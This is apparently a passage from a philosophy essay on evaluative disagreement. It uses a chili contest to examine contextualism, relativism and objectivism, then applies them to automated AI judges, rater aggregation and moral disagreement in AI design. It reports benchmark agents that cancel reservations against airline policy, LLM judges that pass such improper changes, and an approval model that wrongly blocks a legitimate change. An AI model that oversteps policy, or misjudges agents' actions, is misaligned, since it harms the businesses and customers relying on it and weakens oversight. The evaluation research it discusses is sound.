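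People who hold any of these views can tell Ana to think again if she had false information, didn't taste the chili or swapped the weights. Once she has corrected her score to 8, a contextualist or a relativist can say that her new verdict is true by her own standard, but an objectivist can't yet call it true, because Ana and Ben may both be using poor criteria.

Ben can find out why Ana gave 4 without choosing a theory. He can tell her who made the sauce, hand her a spoon, or point to the weights on her sheet. If she changes her score, she made a mistake by her own criteria. If she answers that she meant to count heat for more, he has probably found a difference of standards. He can't be certain, because a proud juror may invent a criterion to cover up a mistake, but he can check how she scored the other bowls. If she counted flavour for three quarters of the score in all of them, her explanation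 isn't very convincing.

When Ana ignores the published criteria, the organisers can correct her score without settling any question about chili. An objectivist who believes that heat matters most could say that she was right about the chili but wrong to score it as she did. A relativist can make a similar distinction using Lasersohn's idea that people sometimes judge from a standpoint other than their own. On this view, the organisers asked Ana to judge from the contest's standpoint, but she judged from her own.

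### Whether a standard can be wrong

Learning that Ana holds other criteria may not satisfy Ben, because he may think hers are bad. Objectivists can agree with him most directly, since they believe in a standard that her criteria might fail to match. *Gastronomic Realism* describes one such view, that there are facts about how good foods and drinks are that don't depend on our beliefs, and concedes that it seems implausible at first, "even silly". Doerfler (2012), in *A Comedy of Errors*, defends a similar view of "funny" despite the wide differences in what people find funny. But even if there are facts about good chili, Ben still has to show that flavour matters more than heat.

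A definition of what makes chili good might help Ben. Patridge and Jordan (2018) propose that a thing is funny if and only if it gives people a good enough reason, of the right kind, to be amused. If we similarly define good chili as chili that gives people a good enough reason, of the right kind, to enjoy it, Ben can object to a juror who praises a bowl because the cook bribed her, since a bribe is the wrong kind of reason to enjoy a dish. But flavour and heat both seem to be reasons of the right kind, and the definition doesn't rank them.

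Relativists have less to offer Ben. Kölbel holds that a person's responses limit which perspective she can have, so if hot food makes Ana miserable, Ben can tell her that she has misjudged her own standard. He can't use this argument against somebody who loves hot food. A contextualist can also correct Ana about what her criteria are, but calling them bad means evaluating them by further criteria, which she may not share. An expressivist can oppose her criteria, but he still needs to give her a reason to abandon them.

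Ben can look for that reason in the purpose of the contest. If the winning chili will feed two hundred people at the village supper, many of them children, then counting heat for three quarters of the score is a poor way to choose it. Ana can accept this argument and still love hot chili. Her role as a juror may give him another reason. She may choose her own food by any criteria she likes, but she owes the cooks a verdict based on criteria they could have known about, applied equally to all of them. Sometimes the reason is ethical. If Ana marks down every bowl from a family that has recently moved to the village, Ben can tell her to stop without having a theory of good chili.

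People who hold any of the four views can argue in these ways. Each argument depends on a further evaluative claim, for example that the children should be able to eat the supper. Ana could reject that claim too, but she is much less likely to. If she did, Ben would have to find out whether she had the facts wrong, perhaps about how many children were coming, or whether she cared less than he did about feeding them.

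## AI systems whose evaluations differ from people's

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts and nine automated methods of judging replies disagreed about how a voice assistant should answer a cook who is short of time. The experts preferred a single sentence, while the automated methods all chose a long, thorough reply. Such methods rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue.

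If the nine methods were jurors at the chili contest, Ben would ask for their reasons and look at their score sheets to find out whether they had overlooked the cook's hurry or given it more weight. But when an automated judge rates one answer as better, it may not even be clear whose standard the verdict is based on.

### Four candidates for the standard

The standard could be the user's. If the user is a cook who wants to get back to the stove, a short answer is better for her. The standard could also be the developer's, if the developer has instructed the AI judge to reward complete answers.

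The standard could also come from raters, whom developers pay to compare answers. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program called a reward model learns which answers the raters prefer, and developers use it to train a language model to give similar answers. The raters may have had plenty of time to read. Finally, the judge might have a standard that nobody intended.

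Two of the nine methods were reward models. On a scale from 1 (the same ranking as the experts) to −1 (the reverse ranking), they scored −0.50 and −0.20. Lin and colleagues attribute these poor results to the models having learned preferences for generally helpful answers, which favour detail. Most of the test conversations were about companionship and emotional support, where the experts liked brevity. The models may have reproduced their own raters' standard quite accurately and still have been poor guides to what the cook needed.

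An objectivist would say that one reply is better regardless of what the user, the developer or the raters prefer. On this view, the experts' preference is evidence of which reply is better, and an automated judge could in principle be right when all of these people are wrong.

Contextualists need to know which standard the context supplies, but it is hard to say who is speaking when a program prints a verdict. If the developer told the program to choose for a cook in a hurry, "better" means better for that cook, and the nine methods were wrong. Without such an instruction, the context may not determine what "better" means.

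On MacFarlane's relativism, the cook assesses the AI judge's verdict by her own standard, regardless of who built the judge. She can call the verdict false even if it is true by the raters' standard. A nonindexical contextualist would count the verdict as accurate if it is true by the judge's own standard, and so has to decide whether the judge has one.

This matters even more to expressivists. If "this answer is better" expresses a preference and the judge has no preferences, the words must express somebody else's preference or none at all. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, raises this difficulty for moral judgements and thinks it also arises for the expressivists' opponents, since an AI system may have neither the emotions and desires that expressivists appeal to nor, in the human sense, the beliefs that their opponents appeal to.

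### Whether a language model has a standpoint

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model doesn't value anything. They divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that a language model does something different at each. The most relevant stages here are those involving motivation and value. People judge success by their goals and emotions, and someone who judges badly may lose money, friends or a good reputation. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. Training it on raters' preferences changes the probabilities, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this only teaches the model to behave as if it had preferences. On their view, its verdict on which of two replies is better is a prediction about text.

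In one reported finding, a model rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose. This is a strange set of values, but people's moral judgements can be inconsistent too, so the example doesn't show that the model has no values.

One reply is that having a standpoint depends on what a system can do rather than what it feels. Lu proposes that an AI system would have its own ethics if it could work out moral principles for itself, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu compares the chess computer Deep Blue with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. People attributed Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov to its human-designed rules and enormous searches, whereas AlphaGo found new strategies that professional players then studied. Lu thinks we may have good reason to credit a system with capacities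 of its own when rules imposed from outside no longer explain what it does.

Lu doesn't believe current language models have passed this test for ethics, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. The system that Lin and colleagues built makes this less obvious. Its language models study experts' ratings, write criteria that could explain them, and revise the criteria when the resulting scores don't match. The models produced some criteria that no expert had stated, such as that elaboration is a fault when the user is pressed for time. But they revise the criteria to match the experts, and Lu doesn't count adjustment to outside feedback as moral reflection.

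A verdict can also follow a standard without anybody's feelings being involved. The organisers of the chili contest can use its published criteria to correct a score. Similarly, if we find that an automated judge consistently scores long answers higher, we can predict its next verdicts. So even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a language model doesn't care about anything, its verdicts may still follow a standard. They do have a point about authority, though, since the cook has no reason to prefer long answers just because a program consistently favours them.

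### When a company has already set the standard

People can more easily call an automated judge mistaken when they have agreed in advance on what it should check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, a public test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In one conversation, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent politely does so even though the airline's policy forbids it.

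Im recorded 2,160 conversations and evaluated each in several ways. One method compared the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct result and checked that the agent had taken the required actions. Another gave the transcript to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which passed or failed the agent. A third also gave the model the company's policy. The last was a simple rule that failed the agent if it changed the database when the task called for no change, or left it unchanged when the task called for one.

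When the language model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of the conversations. The language model passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the comparison failed.

Because these figures don't show which method was right, two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im argues that we can treat disagreement with this kind of reference standard as misclassification.

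In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made. Another 55 were correct in all three respects. The table shows how the methods did when the language models could read complete transcripts. Im tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on the sample. The percentages are weighted to estimate agreement over all 2,160 conversations.

| Method | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Improper changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
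|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

The simple rule had an advantage because it used the test's own record of whether each task called for a change. But missing information doesn't fully explain the smaller model's failure, since giving it the policy hardly helped. Given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every improper change, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

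The smaller model's consistency suggests that it wasn't making random slips. Perhaps it was applying a different standard, such as whether the conversation had gone smoothly. Its verdicts would still be unacceptable to an airline that wants to know whether its agent wrongly cancels tickets. The model would be in the same position as Ana when she ignored the contest's published criteria.

Even a written policy didn't settle every disagreement. The two labellers, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, at first agreed about policy compliance in only 65.0% of the conversations. They found they needed a clearer criterion, and decided that an agent had complied if the final result was within the policy, even if it had made and corrected mistakes along the way. They were negotiating, fairly explicitly, over the word "compliant". When they relabelled the conversations, their agreement rose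 to 74.2%, though much of that could have been due to chance because both now answered "compliant" more often.

The two labellers had to discuss 62 of the 120 conversations before they had a final answer to every question. Im also checked the results using only labels the two had agreed on independently. That left 10 improper changes, all of which the smaller model had passed with or without the policy. The evidence that it missed this kind of error is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how well it understood policy in general. On policy compliance, none of the main methods did better than a rule that always answered "compliant".

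Im found a different kind of disagreement when a language model had to approve an agent's changes before the agent made them. In one conversation, the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change to an order, saying that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The record did confirm this, but the software had cut it off after 800 characters, and the order's status came at character 950. Im had to check the model's input to find this out. The rejection came from missing information rather than a stricter standard, so retraining the model to be more lenient would not have addressed the cause.

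### When the experts are divided

Lin and colleagues, who work at Amap, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, wanted an automated judge of whether a reply in an open-ended conversation sounds human. They had no company policy to consult for judging these replies. They write that "when two listeners disagree on whether a reply sounds natural, neither is wrong". This amounts to claiming that faultless disagreement is possible, and they designed their system around that claim.

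Three experts independently scored 712 replies as 0 (a fatal fault), 1 (poor) or 2 (good). All three agreed on 364 (51.1%). Some disagreements were about length and tone, and others were about how the user was feeling or whether to offer advice. For instance, one person may find a brief reply cold while another appreciates its restraint.

Lin and colleagues therefore require the system to match the experts when they agree, but when they disagree, its judgement need only fall within the range of reasonable human opinions. The system learned its criteria from a separate set of 200 replies, all scored unanimously, so that any mismatch would indicate a fault in the criteria rather than a difference between experts.

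This worked well on the replies where the experts agreed. Lin and colleagues tested the system on pairs of these replies from conversations it hadn't learned from. It matched the experts' choice, including ties, for 78% of the pairs, while the best of the nine other methods matched it for 58%. Lin and colleagues don't give a similar figure for the replies on which the experts disagreed, but describe two examples of judgements that they consider reasonable.

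In the first example, the experts gave scores of 0, 1 and 2, which are all the possible scores, so no score could have fallen outside their range. In the second example, the experts gave a reply passing or good scores, but the system objected that the reply offered a medical diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. Lin and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, which they can do because they don't limit reasonable opinions to the scores the experts gave. But then somebody has to decide which other opinions are reasonable, and the experts' scores can't settle that.

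The medical example also shows why the system shouldn't always be required to match a unanimous panel. If all three experts had given the reply a 2, the system would have had to approve it despite its bad medical advice. The experts might all be good judges of conversation but know very little about medicine.

All nine automated methods preferred the long answer given to the cook, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a shared assumption that more detail means better quality. A panel of people can share an assumption too, so for some replies it would help to ask a person with different knowledge, such as a doctor, even if the original panel is unanimous.

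The rule can also be too lenient, because experts may disagree by accident. Suppose that all three think a reply deserves a 2, but each of them enters a wrong score on one reply in twenty. At least one of them will then slip on about one reply in seven:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

The system would not have to match anyone on these replies, even though the experts don't really disagree about them. With ten equally careful experts, the proportion would rise to about two in five, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A larger panel would make the evaluation more informative, but the rule would require a definite answer on fewer replies.

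One remedy is to have experts score some replies twice, as Im did with the language model. If an expert gives a reply 0 on Monday and 2 on Friday, her disagreement with her colleagues may be due to carelessness or uncertainty. If she gives the same score both times and explains that the reply was too cold, the disagreement probably reflects her standard. The scores alone, whether unanimous or split, don't show whether they reflect the experts' standards.

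### What to keep from a panel's ratings

Developers who train a system on people's ratings have to decide what to do when the raters disagree. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cleo, judge four replies to someone who has had a bad day at work:

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority label | Share calling it good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no advice | Good | Good | Bad | Good | 2/3 |
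| Short, with advice | Bad | Good | Good | Good | 2/3 |
| Long, no advice | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 1/3 |
| Long, with advice | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad | 1/3 |

Suppose three people label replies as good or bad. Ana dislikes advice, Cleo wants it, and Ben dislikes long replies. If the developer keeps only the majority label for each reply, Ana's and Cleo's preferences cancel out, and a system trained on the labels will learn exactly Ben's standard, that short replies are good and long ones are bad. The majority labels contain no evidence that advice matters to anyone.

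The developer could instead train the system to predict how the ratings will divide, a method called soft labelling. The system would then learn that short replies please two people in three and long ones please one in three. This is better because the system would no longer treat short replies as good for everybody. But it would make the same prediction for the first two replies, although Ana objects to one and Cleo to the other. The predicted shares also wouldn't show whether the person who called a reply bad was careless or had a different standard.

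With a model of each rater, the system could learn that Ana and Cleo want opposite things. It could then use its model of Cleo to advise a new user with similar tastes. Another approach, jury learning, lets a developer choose what sort of people make up a panel and predicts how they would vote. Both methods put off the decision about how to combine the ratings until someone uses them. Both also need more information about each rater, since a developer can't learn much about Cleo's tastes from a single rating.

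Lin and colleagues object that soft labels treat replies on which people agree the same way as replies on which they differ. A system that aims only to match the spread of ratings also cannot offer a reasonable judgement that no rater gave. Modelling individual raters doesn't fully solve this second problem. If none of the three raters notices bad medical advice, accurate models of them won't flag it either. And if one rater is careless or bigoted, the most accurate model of that rater will reproduce the carelessness or bigotry.

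A developer doesn't need a theory of what "good" means to choose between these methods. An objectivist who thinks Ana is wrong about advice may still want to predict what she will enjoy. A relativist may use a majority label if the assistant can give only one reply to everybody. But the majority label isn't correct merely because the software requires one label per reply.

### Deciding what to do about a disagreement

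Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, criticise the assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They imagine a group testing an AI system for risks. One member notices that combining the system's output with another dataset could expose private information. The others miss this because they don't know about the dataset. If the developer takes a majority vote, it will discard the most useful judgement, even though the question has a right answer and the minority has found it.

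Fazelpour and Fleisher think disagreement is most likely to be worth preserving when a task is complex or uncertain, or when people's experience gives them relevant knowledge. In labelling hate speech, for example, a few raters may recognise an insult that others have never come across, and a majority vote would discard their labels. Developers can't solve this just by recruiting more people from the group under attack, they add, because belonging to a group doesn't automatically make someone an expert on how others mistreat it. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups who have thought about the problem together.

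Fazelpour and Fleisher also want raters to see one another's reasons. If Cleo explains that the person in the conversation had asked for advice, Ana may realise that she overlooked the request. If Ana had already noticed it and still dislikes the reply, the developer has learned something about her standard. The developer can't learn this from raters who work alone and only choose between "good" and "bad". Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest arranging it where it is likely to be most useful, or at least asking raters to write down their reasons.

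We can use the four theories of evaluative language to work out whether Ana and Cleo might both be right. Fazelpour and Fleisher add reasons for finding out more before combining Ana's and Cleo's ratings. They would present opinions according to how well people can support them, and they don't claim that every minority opinion should be preserved. An AI system might give equal space to several equally justified opinions, but if there is a justified consensus, equal space would exaggerate the importance of the few who reject it.

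An AI system sometimes has to act while people still disagree. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the hospital's doctors would choose the younger patient, and four would choose the one who has waited longer. Pamela Robinson's *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three ways of handling such cases.

- A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, such as saving as many years of life as possible, and largely ignores how the doctors are divided.
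- A compromise solution uses the disagreement to find a middle course. The hospital might hold a lottery that gives the younger patient a 60% chance.
- An epistemic solution treats the doctors' opinions as evidence of which choice is morally right. The six opinions would count for more if the doctors had reached them independently.

Robinson argues that we should choose between these approaches by considering moral risk. The moral solution could go badly wrong if the hospital has picked the wrong principle. A compromise could give weight to a terrible view just because many people hold it. The epistemic solution suits objectivists best, since they believe there is a fact that the doctors' opinions could be evidence of. But a theory of what "right" means doesn't establish how reliable the doctors are, so an objectivist who doubts their judgement might still prefer the lottery.

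The patients may also ask why they should accept the decision. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways of giving AI systems acceptable values: collecting moral opinions from many people, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a system to follow written principles. They argue that all three fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. In their view, none gives the people affected good grounds to think a controversial decision is correct, or good political reasons to accept it even if they think it is wrong.

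AI evaluations also raise a question of legitimacy, which a theory of meaning doesn't address. An airline may decide which tickets its agent can cancel, and Im could use the airline's policy to correct an automated judge. It is much less obvious that an AI company, or the raters it hires, may decide who should get a kidney. Relativists and objectivists who think the company's decision is wrong would both still need a political argument about who should make such decisions.

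Lu considers a more extreme case, a superintelligence that outperforms every human at moral reasoning and other tasks. If it reached moral conclusions that people found alien, relativists could say that it was judging from a different background. Lu finds this explanation inadequate. People excuse other cultures partly because they think they would have made the same judgements if they had grown up there, but nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. Lu also repeats the common criticism that relativism provides no criterion for deciding between conflicting moral systems, so a relativist would have little advice to give if a conflict with the superintelligence threatened human survival.

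A relativist could still oppose the system's plan, as relativists can oppose dogfighting, but she couldn't offer a neutral argument that the system would have to accept. Lu recognises that objectivists have trouble too. If there are moral facts for everyone to discover, a superintelligence is more likely to know them than we are. That seems to be a reason to defer to it, but it is little help to people who don't trust its judgement and can't follow its reasoning.

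Lu considers the more practical question of what might happen if developers built one of these theories into an AI adviser. A system that treated moral claims as expressions of attitude could learn what people approve of and adapt to different cultures, but it would also tend to reproduce their prejudices and would have no principled way to choose between conflicting attitudes. A system that looked for objective moral facts might mistake a common bias for a moral fact and apply it rigidly. One that recognised several basic values might fail to decide in time when they conflicted. Developers would have to guard against different failures depending on which theory they chose, even if philosophers never agreed on which was true.
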